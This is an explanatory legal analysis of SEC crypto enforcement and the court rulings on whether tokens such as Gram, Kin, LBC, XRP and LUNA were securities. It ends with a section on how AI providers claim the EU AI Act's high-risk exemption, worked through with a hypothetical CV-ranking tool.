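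The judges thought that the DAO report had given adequate warning that some tokens could be securities. They left open whether the SEC had departed so far from past practice with any particular token that the company lacked notice. Bibas agreed with the result but wrote separately to say that the SEC's approach raised a serious constitutional problem. He noted that the SEC had sued Coinbase and its rival Binance one day apart but treated the same tokens differently. Of the tokens listed on both exchanges, it had called six securities only in the Coinbase case and three only in the Binance case. At the hearing, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether bitcoin was a security, although Gensler had called it a "non-security commodity" that January. Bibas also objected to the SEC using Coinbase's own screening questionnaire as evidence that the company knew the law, because this gave companies a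 reason not to screen at all.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

Gensler left office a week after the ruling. Mark Uyeda, a commissioner who had dissented from several crypto cases, then led a Republican-majority Commission as acting chair until Atkins took over (Gibson Dunn, *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update*, 2025). The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February and the Binance case in May. Cornerstone Research counted seven dismissals by the SEC over the year. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026) notes that the SEC dismissed cases "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again.

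According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*, the SEC attributed the dismissals to its discretion and its plans to reform crypto regulation, not to "any assessment of the merits". Other companies therefore learned no more about the law from the dismissals than they had from settlements.

The SEC brought 27% fewer new actions of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, but crypto enforcement fell much further. Of the 13 crypto actions in 2025, Gensler's SEC brought five in January. The new leadership brought the other eight, which all alleged fraud, so none was only about registration. The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, reports from Cornerstone's data that the number of SEC attorneys leading crypto investigations fell from 101 in 2023 to 33 in 2025.

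On 17 March 2026 the SEC, joined by the CFTC, published the general statement that companies had been requesting, and withdrew the 2019 framework. The statement sorts crypto assets into five categories: digital commodities, such as bitcoin; digital collectibles; digital tools, such as a membership or a ticket; stablecoins, which aim to hold a constant value; and digital securities, which are conventional securities in token form. The first three are not securities in themselves. An issuer can still sell one as part of an investment contract, by promising work from which buyers expect to profit, but the asset can later separate from that contract. The commissioners have thus adopted a position close to the one Hinman described in 2018.

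An agency can issue an interpretation like this without taking public comment, and later commissioners can withdraw it as easily as these commissioners withdrew the framework. Congress could make the division permanent. The CLARITY Act, a bill that would split the crypto market between the SEC and the CFTC, passed the House of Representatives in July 2025. The law firm Dechert reported that the Senate left for its August 2026 recess without advancing the bill, and that the SEC responded by proposing rules that are open to public comment. The Senate failed to advance the bill again in September. Atkins has said that legislation is still indispensable, because without it a "future rogue regulator" could undo his work.

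### The argument over regulation by enforcement

The SEC's critics say it punished companies for breaking rules it would not spell out. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who often dissented alongside Uyeda, said in April 2024 that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried." Gensler replied that the rules were old and familiar. He said Clayton's SEC had already brought some 80 crypto actions, including the one against Ripple, although Cornerstone counts 70 under Clayton. Gurbir Grewal, Gensler's enforcement director, said companies really wanted "a different set of rules than those that apply to everyone else."

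Whether the SEC gave enough notice depends on who was complaining. An issuer that sold tokens to the public after July 2017 to finance an unbuilt network had the DAO report, soon followed by the Munchee order and later the staff framework, all of which suggested that such sales were securities offerings. A rule would probably have added little, except perhaps an exemption. Most of Clayton's cases concerned new offerings, but Gensler's SEC moved on to exchanges, lending platforms and staking programs, which pay people for locking up tokens to help run a network. The exchanges had a better complaint, because they had to judge tokens that other people had issued years earlier, with no official view on most of them. The SEC could answer that it only had to prove that one listed token was a security, and that its lists were only examples. That is a fair legal argument, but it did not help an exchange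 decide which tokens to remove.

Grewal also said that court after court had rejected the industry's arguments. That was mostly true, but in 2023 a judge found that Ripple's sales of XRP on exchanges were not sales of investment contracts, while its sales to institutions were.

The claim that companies evaded the law on purpose fits some of them. Two thirds of the cases under Gensler alleged fraud, and the SEC had evidence that Ripple had received legal warnings about its token. The claim fits Coinbase less well, because Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules eleven months before the lawsuit. But Coinbase also kept listing tokens and earning fees from them while it waited.

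Critics have a stronger argument about public comment. The Third Circuit was right that the law lets an agency choose lawsuits over rules, but a court can settle only some of the questions in a lawsuit. A judge deciding whether a token was a security when a company sold it cannot also redesign the custody rules so that a broker can legally hold the token, which was the sort of change Coinbase had asked for.

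Defenders of the SEC, including the securities law scholar James Park, argue that individual cases suit new products because an agency can learn from varied facts before it writes a rule. Tokens did vary widely, and a rule written in 2017 would probably have addressed the wrong things. But the SEC could only build up law this way if judges ruled on the cases, and most of the issuers settled. At the end of 2024, 51 of its crypto lawsuits were still pending, and in ten of them, including the one against Coinbase, the SEC had not alleged fraud. Two months later it dropped the Coinbase case, before the courts reached a final decision on whether the exchange had been wrong to say that the tokens it listed were not securities.

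## What the courts decided about tokens

A few companies refused to settle, so judges had to consider whether those companies had been right about their own tokens. Seven of these lawsuits, against five issuers and two exchanges, produced most of the law. One of the exchanges, Binance, had also issued a token.

| Company | How it described the token | Complaint | Main ruling | Outcome | Time to end of case |
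|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Gram, a currency | Oct 2019 | Mar 2020: judge blocks delivery | Returns $1.2 billion, pays $18.5 million | 8 months |
| Kik | Kin, a currency for apps | Jun 2019 | Sep 2020: illegal securities sale | Pays $5 million | 16 months |
| LBRY | LBC, a digital currency its network needed | Mar 2021 | Nov 2022: illegal securities sale | Pays $111,614 and closes | 27 months |
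| Ripple | XRP, a currency for payments | Dec 2020 | Jul 2023: sales to institutions illegal, sales on exchanges legal | $125 million penalty | 56 months |
| Terraform | UST, a stablecoin, and its sister token LUNA | Feb 2023 | Dec 2023: tokens sold as securities; Apr 2024: jury finds fraud | Agrees to $4.55 billion with its founder | 16 months |
| Coinbase | Other companies' tokens, not securities | Jun 2023 | Mar 2024: most of the case can proceed | SEC drops case | 21 months |
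| Binance | BNB, a token for cheaper trading fees | Jun 2023 | Jun 2024: part of the case can proceed | SEC drops case | 24 months |

Trial judges made all of these rulings. Five of the cases were in the federal court in Manhattan, LBRY's was in New Hampshire and Binance's was in Washington. A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same court, so a ruling on one token could not settle the status of another. Only Telegram's case took less time than the median crypto lawsuit.

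### Telegram and Kik sell in two steps

Telegram, the company behind the messaging app, raised $1.7 billion in early 2018 from 175 wealthy buyers by promising them 2.9 billion Grams once its blockchain was running. Following the logic of the SAFT, Telegram conceded that the purchase contracts were securities and claimed the exemption for private offerings. It argued that the Grams themselves would be a commodity because holders could spend them from the first day. The SEC sued on 11 October 2019, about three weeks before Telegram's deadline for delivering the Grams.

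In *Opinion and Order* (2020), Judge P. Kevin Castel considered Telegram's purchase contracts and the expected resales of Grams together, as the Supreme Court had done with the Howey Company's land deeds and service contracts. He found that the security was the whole scheme. The Gram alone was "little more than alphanumeric cryptographic sequence." He judged the scheme as it stood in 2018, when Telegram and the buyers made their bargain, so it did not help Telegram that people might later use Grams as money.

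Most of Castel's evidence came from the terms of the sale. The first group of buyers paid about $0.38 per Gram and the second about $1.33, while Telegram's formula put the price at launch near $3.62. The first group could not resell until three to 18 months after launch, and Castel reasoned that nobody who wanted a currency to spend would lock up millions of dollars for that long. Telegram had also approached venture capital firms instead of people who needed a means of payment. It told them that a foundation could buy Grams to support the price, and that the app's users, some 300 million a month by the time of the ruling, would create demand. Castel thought that if the whole team left for the British Virgin Islands just after launch, Grams would still exist but would probably lack the mass adoption that buyers needed to profit.

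Telegram pointed to its disclaimers, including a January 2020 statement that "Grams won't help you get rich", but it posted this after the SEC had sued. Each buyer had also warranted that they were not buying to resell. Castel said this promise "rings hollow", since Telegram could not have raised so much money from people who meant to keep their Grams.

The ruling was preliminary, so the SEC had to show only a substantial likelihood that it would win, and neither side called live witnesses. Castel also said that a token used by a decentralized community, with no common enterprise running it, would probably not be a security. But the injunction decided the matter in practice, because Telegram could not deliver the Grams. About three quarters of the money had come from outside the United States, and Telegram asked Castel to let those buyers have their Grams. He refused on 1 April (U.S. District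 Court for the Southern District of New York, *Opinion and Order*, 2020), and Telegram abandoned the project.

Kik, another messaging company, sold a token called Kin in September 2017. It first raised about $50 million from 50 accredited investors, who bought through SAFTs at a 30% discount. The day after that sale closed, it began selling to the public, raising $49.2 million from about 10,000 people. Kik described Kin as a currency for chat, games and other apps. When Kik distributed the tokens, holders had a digital wallet and some stickers, but there was nothing they could buy with Kin.

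In *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) found the facts clear enough to decide without a trial. Kik's chief executive had toured several cities to promote Kin, and had explained that because the supply was fixed, early buyers "could make a lot of money" if demand grew. He had also said that Kik would have to make Kin succeed because it was keeping 30% of the tokens. Kik's terms of use disclaimed any further obligation to buyers, which Hellerstein treated as relevant but not decisive because Kik had promised a great deal outside the contract. Kin was in use in 57 apps by 2020, but this did not change what buyers could do with it in 2017.

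Kik also lost the exemption for its private sale. Hellerstein applied a five-part test for whether two sales should be treated as one, and four parts favored combining Kik's private and public sales. They had a single financing plan and purpose, took place at about the same time and ended with identical tokens. They differed only in the form of payment, which was dollars in one and ether in the other. Castel had reached a similar result by treating Telegram's first buyers as underwriters, meaning people who buy securities from an issuer in order to distribute them to the public.

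The two rulings made the SAFT largely unusable in practice, at least for issuers that planned a public market from the start. But they did not disprove the theory in the SAFT white paper, which was about tokens that already work, because neither company had a working token when it took buyers' money.

### LBRY's token already worked

LBRY, a small company in New Hampshire, was a better test. Its video-sharing network had no central host and had been running since June 2016. People spent its token, LBC, to publish videos, tip their makers or promote a channel. LBRY never held an initial coin offering, but it kept 400 million LBC for itself at the start and sold some over several years, including 9.8 million directly to the public and 44.1 million through trading platforms.

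According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Memorandum and Order* (2022), LBRY did not contest that buyers of its token, LBC, had invested money in a common enterprise. It argued that many of them wanted LBC in order to use it, and pointed to its many disclaimers. Judge Paul Barbadoro found that the company had been "acutely aware" of the token's value as an investment and had made sure that potential buyers were too. In posts and messages, LBRY staff had tied the long-term value of LBC to the team's work on the network. LBRY replied that the SEC had picked out a tiny share of everything it had ever published, according to *Court Rules in Favor of SEC in LBRY Enforcement Action* (Drylewski, Levi and Michael, 2022). Barbadoro was not persuaded, because buyers can learn of a promise of profit without the company repeating it.

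Barbadoro also reasoned that by keeping hundreds of millions of tokens, LBRY had signalled to buyers that it would work to raise their value, even if it had said nothing. Morrison Foerster's *Court Rules LBRY Token Is a Security in Another SEC Crypto* highlights this part of the ruling for other issuers. It is also the most doubtful part, because nearly every issuer keeps some of its tokens, just as a company selling plots of land may keep some of the land next to them. If that were enough to make something a security, what buyers were told would hardly matter. Barbadoro did not need this argument, because LBRY's own statements supported his ruling.

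The judge in SEC v. LBRY accepted that some people bought the company's token, LBC, to use it, but held that a token can have a real use and still be sold as an investment. The SEC had said the same in its order against Munchee, which no judge reviewed.

The SEC asked LBRY for $22 million in repaid gains and a $22 million penalty. *Overdue*, a dissent by SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, objected to the whole case and noted that the SEC had never alleged fraud. After a hearing, the SEC cut its request to $111,614, about a quarter of one percent of the original, and the judge approved it. According to DL News, he also barred LBRY from further unregistered offerings because it had continued selling in some form after the lawsuit began and had never admitted that the sales were unlawful. The company shut down.

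At the *SEC v LBRY Motion Hearing* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2023), Barbadoro reminded the SEC's lawyer that his order dealt with LBRY's own offerings and "not secondary sales". People who had bought LBC from other holders wanted him to say whether the token itself was a security, but he declined because the SEC had not litigated that question.

### Ripple: the buyer on an exchange

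The Ripple case raised the question Barbadoro had left undecided, with far more money at stake. Ripple promoted XRP as a currency for moving money across borders, and the SEC sued in December 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2024) summarises how Judge Analisa Torres grouped the transactions. Ripple had sold $728 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts and another $757 million on exchanges through automated trading programs. It had also distributed XRP to employees, developers and others as payment or grants.

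On 13 July 2023 Judge Torres held that Ripple's sales of XRP to institutions were investment contracts and that its other sales were not. In *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, Baker (2023) describes the decision as a blow to the SEC's crypto campaign, although Ripple lost on the institutional sales, which had brought in nearly half the money it raised by selling XRP.

Ripple's sales to institutions easily met the Howey test. Ripple had pooled the institutions' money and told them in brochures and meetings that its work would increase demand for XRP. Some contracts restricted resale, which made little sense for someone buying a currency to use. The employees and developers fell outside the test because they had not paid Ripple any money.

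Torres reasoned that people who bought XRP on exchanges could not reasonably expect Ripple to use their money to raise the token's value, because they could not know whether they were paying Ripple. A computer matches orders on an exchange, and neither side learns who the other is. Since 2017 Ripple's sales had made up less than 1% of the world's XRP trading, so the great majority of exchange buyers gave Ripple nothing, and those who did pay Ripple were in the same position as someone who bought from a stranger. Institutions, by contrast, knew that they were paying Ripple and had heard its plans directly. The SEC relied on public statements by Ripple's executives, but these were spread over eight years and many outlets, and Torres doubted that ordinary buyers had seen them or could have made sense of them. Some buyers surely hoped that Ripple's work would make them money, but she held that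 such hopes were not enough without a promise that reached them through the sale.

The ruling's weak point is the link it draws between knowing the seller and expecting a profit. The Howey test asks whether buyers were led to rely on a promoter's efforts, and people can rely on Ripple's efforts without knowing whether they are buying from Ripple or a stranger. People who buy a company's newly issued shares on an exchange often do not know who is selling either, though the comparison is imperfect because the statute names stock as a security. The ruling also protected hedge funds, which could demand information for themselves, and left the general public without the disclosures that registration exists to provide. In its opening brief on appeal, the SEC (2025) argued that Ripple had promoted XRP to everyone and that exchange buyers had the same reasons as institutions to expect a profit.

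The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. Torres did not say that XRP could never be sold as an investment contract on an exchange, and she did not rule on resales between people who had no connection with Ripple. She repeated this in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2023), which refused the SEC permission to appeal early. She said she had applied settled law to the evidence and that the SEC had failed to prove its case about those sales.

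The SEC asked for about $2 billion, and in August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, as Law360 reported. She refused to order Ripple to hand back its gains because the SEC had not shown that the institutions had lost money. The *Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) also barred Ripple from selling unregistered securities in the future.

### Terraform: what the issuer told the market

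Terraform Labs issued UST, a token meant to stay at one dollar. UST had no dollars in reserve, and an algorithm was supposed to hold its price by letting people swap it for a second token, LUNA. Terraform also promoted Anchor, a program that paid UST holders interest of up to about 20% a year. In May 2022 both tokens collapsed, with losses of tens of billions of dollars. The SEC sued Terraform in February 2023 for fraud and unregistered sales. Shearman & Sterling's *In Denying Motion To Dismiss In Terraform Cryptocurrency Case* (2023) links the collapse to several bankruptcies.

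Terraform asked Judge Jed Rakoff to dismiss the case, and by the time he ruled, on 31 July 2023, it could rely on Torres's decision from two and a half weeks earlier. He refused, openly disagreeing with Torres. *Judge rejects Ripple approach, Terraform will face fraud charges* (Tonkovic, 2023) reports that Rakoff declined to distinguish between tokens by how they were sold. In a passage reproduced by JD Supra, he wrote that Howey "makes no such distinction between purchasers". He asked whether the defendants' actions and statements would lead a reasonable person to expect profits from the defendants' efforts, regardless of whether that person bought from Terraform or from another holder.

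The SEC alleged that Terraform had used social media, interviews and conferences to try to persuade all kinds of people to buy its tokens, and had said that money from sales would go back into the network and benefit every token holder. Someone who bought on an exchange and believed this had as much reason to expect a profit as an institution did.

Rakoff's reasoning is closer to the objective test in Howey, but it has trouble with resales. When one holder sells LUNA to another, none of the money reaches Terraform, so it is hard to see how the buyer has invested in Terraform's enterprise unless Terraform's promises transfer with the token. If they do, someone has to decide when the promises expire. Rakoff did not decide this, and did not need to, because Terraform was still making promises when the buyers in his case bought.

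Rakoff was also working from the SEC's account, because a judge hearing a motion to dismiss has to assume that the complaint is true. Mayer Brown's *Ripple Is Not a Tidal Wave* (2023) cautioned about this at the time. But in December 2023 Rakoff looked at the evidence and held that the SEC had proved its case on UST (when combined with Anchor), LUNA and two related tokens. He left only the fraud claims for the jury. In April 2024 the jurors found Terraform and its founder, Do Kwon, liable after deliberating for less than two hours.

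Torres thought the two rulings could coexist because Terraform had aimed specific promises at the general public and the SEC had not proved that Ripple had done so. She might have decided the exchange sales the other way if the SEC had shown that Ripple promoted XRP with a tour, a slogan and a 20% return. But the evidence explains only part of the difference, because the judges also disagreed about the law. Torres considered what the buyer in a particular sale could know about that sale, including where the money went, while Rakoff considered what the issuer had led the market to expect. They would therefore have reached different results on the same evidence if the issuer had made public promises and the buyer did not know who was selling.

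### The exchanges

Coinbase and Binance had the most at stake in this disagreement because nearly all trading on an exchange is between strangers. Coinbase, which had not issued the tokens in the complaint, argued that an investment contract needs some obligation that continues after the sale, and that a person who buys a token from another customer gets no promise from anyone. Its lawyer compared the purchase to buying a collectible toy rather than shares in the company that makes it.

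In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument and sided with Rakoff. She noted that the Howey test had never required a formal contract for the future, and that a toy can be worth something to its owner even if its maker goes out of business. On her reading of the complaint, a token has no value apart from the network its developers are building, so anyone who buys the token is buying into that network. She examined two of the tokens that Coinbase listed, SOL and CHZ, though one would have been enough. Both issuers had publicly described what they would do with the proceeds. The only significant claim she dismissed was that Coinbase's wallet software made the company a broker.

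Her distinction works best for young networks. Bitcoin also has no value apart from its network, yet the SEC did not treat it as a security. The difference must lie in how decentralized the network is, the question Hinman raised in 2018. An exchange would have to judge this for hundreds of tokens and reassess them as their networks changed.

Three months later, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled the opposite way on resales. Binance had sold BNB in 2017 with a promise to spend a fifth of its profits on buying back and destroying tokens, which would make the rest scarcer. Jackson let the SEC pursue its claims over that first sale and Binance's own later sales of BNB, but dismissed the claim over sales by other holders on the exchange. The SEC's lawyers had described a token as the embodiment of an investment contract. Jackson thought this confused the contract with its subject and gave the industry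 no principle for telling which tokens in the market were securities. She still allowed the SEC to go ahead with its claim that Binance was running an unregistered exchange.

Binance also won on BUSD, a stablecoin that it had marketed as worth a steady dollar. Buyers had no reason to expect its price to rise, and Jackson found too little in the complaint to connect it with other profits. UST was also a stablecoin, but Terraform had sold it along with a 20% return. The courts reached opposite results on the two tokens because their promoters had offered buyers different things.

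Issuers' marketing was the SEC's best evidence throughout. The companies wrote it, it was public, and it showed what buyers were led to expect, so the SEC rarely had to prove what any individual buyer was thinking. Castel cited investors' internal memos, but only as support. The SEC lost where it could not connect the issuer's promises to the sale in question, as with Ripple's exchange sales. Disclaimers rarely helped issuers, because judges compared them with everything else the company had said and done.

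The judges mostly avoided declaring that a token was itself a security. Castel ruled on a scheme, Barbadoro ruled on LBRY's own offerings, and Torres said that XRP by itself was not a contract, transaction or scheme. A company that had declared its token was not a security could therefore be right and still have broken the law when it sold the token.

### The fair-notice defence

Kik, LBRY and Ripple all argued that they could not have known the law applied to them, but the judges rejected this argument for the sales they found illegal.

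Kik argued that the term "investment contract" was too vague to enforce, citing the lack of SEC rules on crypto, officials' conflicting statements, and the fact that the SEC had not sued other issuers. Hellerstein held that the Howey test gave an ordinary person a reasonable opportunity to understand what the law covered, since courts had applied it to different schemes for decades. He added that the government did not have to warn every company or every industry. Kik's best precedent was a 1996 decision in which an appeals court excused a defendant because the SEC had tolerated the same practice across the industry for years. Hellerstein distinguished that case by citing Kik's own concession that every token is different and needs its own analysis. On that view, the SEC's silence about one token was not evidence of how the law applied to another.

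The private opinions of SEC officials were therefore irrelevant. CoinDesk's *Kik Suffers Setbacks With 'Void for Vagueness' Defense in SEC Case* reports that the judge had earlier refused to let Kik question the officials.

LBRY's more specific complaint was that, until its own case, the SEC had pursued only companies that held initial coin offerings, which LBRY had not done. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules LBRY Offered Security* reports that Barbadoro answered that being the first of its kind to be sued did not amount to a lack of notice. LBRY could not name any SEC statement that limited the duty to register to initial coin offerings, or any sensible reading of Howey that did. This standard is hard for a company to meet, and it gets harder the less guidance an agency gives, because an agency that says little will seldom contradict itself.

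When Barbadoro set the penalty, he said he should consider both the absence of fraud and "some measure of uncertainty" about the law, according to Baker McKenzie's *The End for LBRY and Commissioner Pierce's Opinion* (2023). A company that had misjudged its status in good faith was still liable, but it could owe much less.

Ripple got the furthest with the fair notice defence. Torres let it develop the defence, and after a long dispute the SEC had to hand over the internal drafts and emails behind Hinman's 2018 speech, the sort of evidence that Kik had wanted. She rejected the defence for the institutional sales, on much the same grounds as Hellerstein. She added that the SEC had been consistent in this area, since it had already brought cases over tokens sold under written contracts to raise funds. She did not have to decide whether Ripple had fair notice about its exchange sales, because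 she had found those lawful. The defence would have been most plausible there, since two judges on the same court disagreed about whether such sales were lawful.

Uncertainty also mattered to the claims against Ripple's chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, and its co-founder, Chris Larsen. The SEC accused them of aiding the illegal sales, so it had to prove that they knew of the wrongdoing or recklessly ignored it. Torres left that question to a jury, but the SEC dropped the claims in October 2023, before trial.

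### The appeals that never finished

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, could have resolved the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff, but the cases that might have taken the question there ended first. Telegram withdrew its appeal and settled. Kik agreed to a judgment with the SEC in which it waived its right to appeal, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Kik Interactive Inc* (2020). Terraform settled after the verdict. LBRY, in another circuit, announced that it would close instead of appealing, according to Bloomberg Law's *LBRY Loses Crypto Fight With SEC, Says It Will Shut Down* (2023).

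The Ripple and Coinbase cases remained. Trial judges were divided on how to read the Howey test, so in January 2025 Failla took the unusual step of pausing the Coinbase case to let Coinbase ask the Second Circuit for an immediate review of her reading. The same month, the SEC filed its brief in the Ripple appeal, days before Gensler left office. The SEC's new leadership dropped the Coinbase case in February, before the appeals court had decided whether to hear Coinbase's appeal.

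The Ripple case took longer to end because there was already a judgment. The SEC and Ripple agreed to end the dispute if Torres would lift the injunction and let Ripple keep all but $50 million of the penalty money, which it had set aside during the appeals. She refused in June 2025, saying that the parties could abandon their appeals but could not cancel a court's final judgment by agreement. They withdrew the appeals that August, and Ripple remained bound by the full $125 million penalty and the injunction, even though the SEC no longer wanted either.

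## How a provider declares that its AI system is not high-risk

A token issuer could decide that its token was not a security without telling any authority why. Under the AI Act, a provider can similarly decide that its system is not high-risk, in one of two ways. It can conclude that the system's intended purpose is not listed in Annex III, in which case it does not have to write anything down. Or it can accept that the use is listed and claim the Article 6(3) exemption, in which case it must record its reasons and register the system.

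Suppose the hiring-tool vendor launches its product after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The tool compares each CV an employer receives for a vacancy with the job advert, scores the applicant from 0 to 100, and shows the recruiter a list ranked from highest to lowest score. The recruiter decides whom to interview. The vendor calls the tool "preparatory" and claims the exemption.

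### Whether the use is on the list

Annex III covers AI meant for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that "analyse and filter job applications" or evaluate candidates. The CV-ranking tool does both. At this stage, it does not matter that a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the answer depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose.

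The vendor might try to stay off the list by selling the tool as general software for comparing documents and excluding recruitment in its terms of service. In the draft, the European Commission rejects this approach if the provider's examples, sales material or product positioning promote the excluded use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. A customer story on the vendor's website about a supermarket chain that used the tool to fill 200 jobs would probably defeat the exclusion, much as Telegram's sales pitch defeated its disclaimers.

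A provider that wrongly decides its system is not on the list leaves less of a record than one that claims the exemption, because it makes no entry in the database. Article 80's special procedure for challenging a provider's declaration also applies only when the provider has claimed the exemption. For other systems, an authority can use its general power under Article 79 if it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk.

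Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, are in a similar position. They cannot use the exemption, but they first have to decide whether their AI is a safety component. If they decide it is not, the AI Act does not require them to document or register that conclusion, although the product's safety law still applies.

### The four conditions

A provider whose system has a listed use can claim the exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions. For each condition, the table gives an example that the Commission accepts in its draft and a feature that would disqualify that example.

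| Condition | Example that qualifies | What would disqualify a system |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material, or labelling it more or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
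| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the individual case |

The Commission wants authorities to read all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats the list as complete, so a provider that meets none of the conditions cannot get the exemption by proving that its system is harmless. A provider that meets one does not need such proof. If an audit found no bias in the CV vendor's scores, it could help show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, but it would not exempt the tool from them.

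The vendor chose the preparatory condition because its tool runs before the recruiter reads anything. The Commission does describe preparatory tasks as ones that come before the actual assessment, such as indexing or searching, but their output also has to be general information. A system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role, and a score of 83 for a named applicant is such an evaluation.

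Suppose 400 people apply, and the recruiter reads down the tool's ranking until she has found ten to interview, which takes her 40 CVs. No person has assessed the other 360 applicants, so for them the ranking replaced the human assessment it was supposed to prepare.

The tool does not meet the other conditions either. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and the recruiter has not yet finished any work that the tool could improve or check for patterns.

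### Profiling

Even if the vendor could persuade an authority that ranking is preparatory, profiling could still make its system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. According to the draft, processing by AI is always automated. CVs contain personal data, and the score estimates how well each applicant would suit a job.

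The vendor's best reply is that its tool compares two documents and does not judge anyone, but a match score is useful only as a judgement about which people are likely to suit the job. The Commission accepts that sorting people by characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. A tool that separates applicants who have a lorry licence from those who do not might therefore escape the profiling rule. It would probably still lose the exemption if it hid the unlicensed applicants from the recruiter, because the Commission accepts a tool for sorting visa files only if it does not filter out or hide documents.

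An authority would have good reason to rely on profiling rather than argue about the word "preparatory", because the profiling rule is in the Act itself, while the narrow reading of "preparatory" is in non-binding guidelines. A commentator quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* (2026) said that the profiling rule "matters enormously for HR systems".

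The rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from an employer's past hiring patterns. Such a system could meet the third condition, but this one is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews.

### The written reasons and the database entry

If the vendor claims the exemption anyway, Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before putting the tool on the market. The Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, identify which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The vendor therefore has to address profiling in writing, and an authority may later read its argument.

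Article 49(2) then requires the vendor to register itself and the tool. The Commission wanted to drop this duty for exempt systems in its Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

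But the Omnibus also shortens the entry by deleting the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system was available, both of which the original Act required. The entry now contains only the provider's name and contact details, those of anyone acting for it, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the condition claimed, and whether the system is still on the market. The CV vendor's entry might give the purpose as "organising job applications" and the condition as "preparatory task". A reader would learn that the vendor has claimed the exemption but not why, and an authority could not tell from the entry whether employers in its country use the tool.

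The public can see even less about systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts entries for these systems in a restricted part of the database. Those entries do not include the condition under which the provider claims its system is not high-risk.

An AI provider keeps its explanation of why its system is not high-risk on file until someone asks for it, whereas most token issuers under MiCA send theirs to an authority. If the provider never registers, an authority can order it to do so. Article 99 of the AI Act sets no maximum fine for failing to document or register an exempt system, so the penalty depends largely on national law.

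### How an authority challenges the declaration

Article 80 requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate an exempted system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk, a phrase the Act does not define. The authority can use the database to run its own checks. Anyone who suspects a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the authority for documents, which the authority must get from the provider if necessary.

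The authority has to base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) "and the Commission guidelines". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a vendor that ignores them is ignoring a text that the authority must use. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that they will become a benchmark for supervisors. The SEC staff's 2019 framework for tokens never had a comparable role in US law.

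The authority would start by asking the CV vendor for its written assessment. Its next questions would probably be about how the tool works in practice:

- What does the score measure, and did the vendor train the tool on employers' past hiring decisions?
- What does the recruiter see first, the CV or the score?
- How far down the list do recruiters usually read?
- What does the sales team promise? An offer to produce "a shortlist in minutes" is hard to square with a preparatory task.
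- Does any other software use the scores, for example to send rejection emails?

The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as a single system if they jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that act in sequence. Under this approach, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category by selling a CV reader, a scorer and an email sender as three separate products, each with a modest task. According to Freshfields, the remaining exception is limited to components that are genuinely separable, have a strictly procedural or preparatory function, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

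On these facts the vendor would very likely lose. The authority would order it to make the tool meet all the high-risk requirements, though the vendor could presumably remove the scoring instead. The authority sets the deadline, and Article 80 gives no minimum or maximum. Under the general procedure in Article 79, the deadline can be no more than 15 working days. The vendor has to correct the tool in every EU country where it sells it, not only in the country that acted.

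Article 80 provides for fines if the vendor misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the vendor misclassified the tool "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Fixing the tool on time does not prevent a fine for deliberate misclassification. A vendor that made an honest mistake and then corrected it seems to be safe under Article 80. But an authority could still argue that the vendor had been breaching the ordinary duties of a high-risk provider since its first sale, and Article 99 punishes such breaches separately. No court has had to decide whether an authority could fine a vendor on that basis.

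The written assessment can therefore help a vendor more than a legal analysis helped a token issuer, because it is evidence of what the vendor believed at launch. But if the file shows that the vendor's lawyers warned about profiling and the sales department overruled them, the authority has the start of a case for circumvention.

### When other countries get involved

If the tool is in use outside the authority's country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it has ordered the vendor to do. If the vendor misses the deadline, the authority must restrict or ban the tool on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and notify the Commission and the other member states again.

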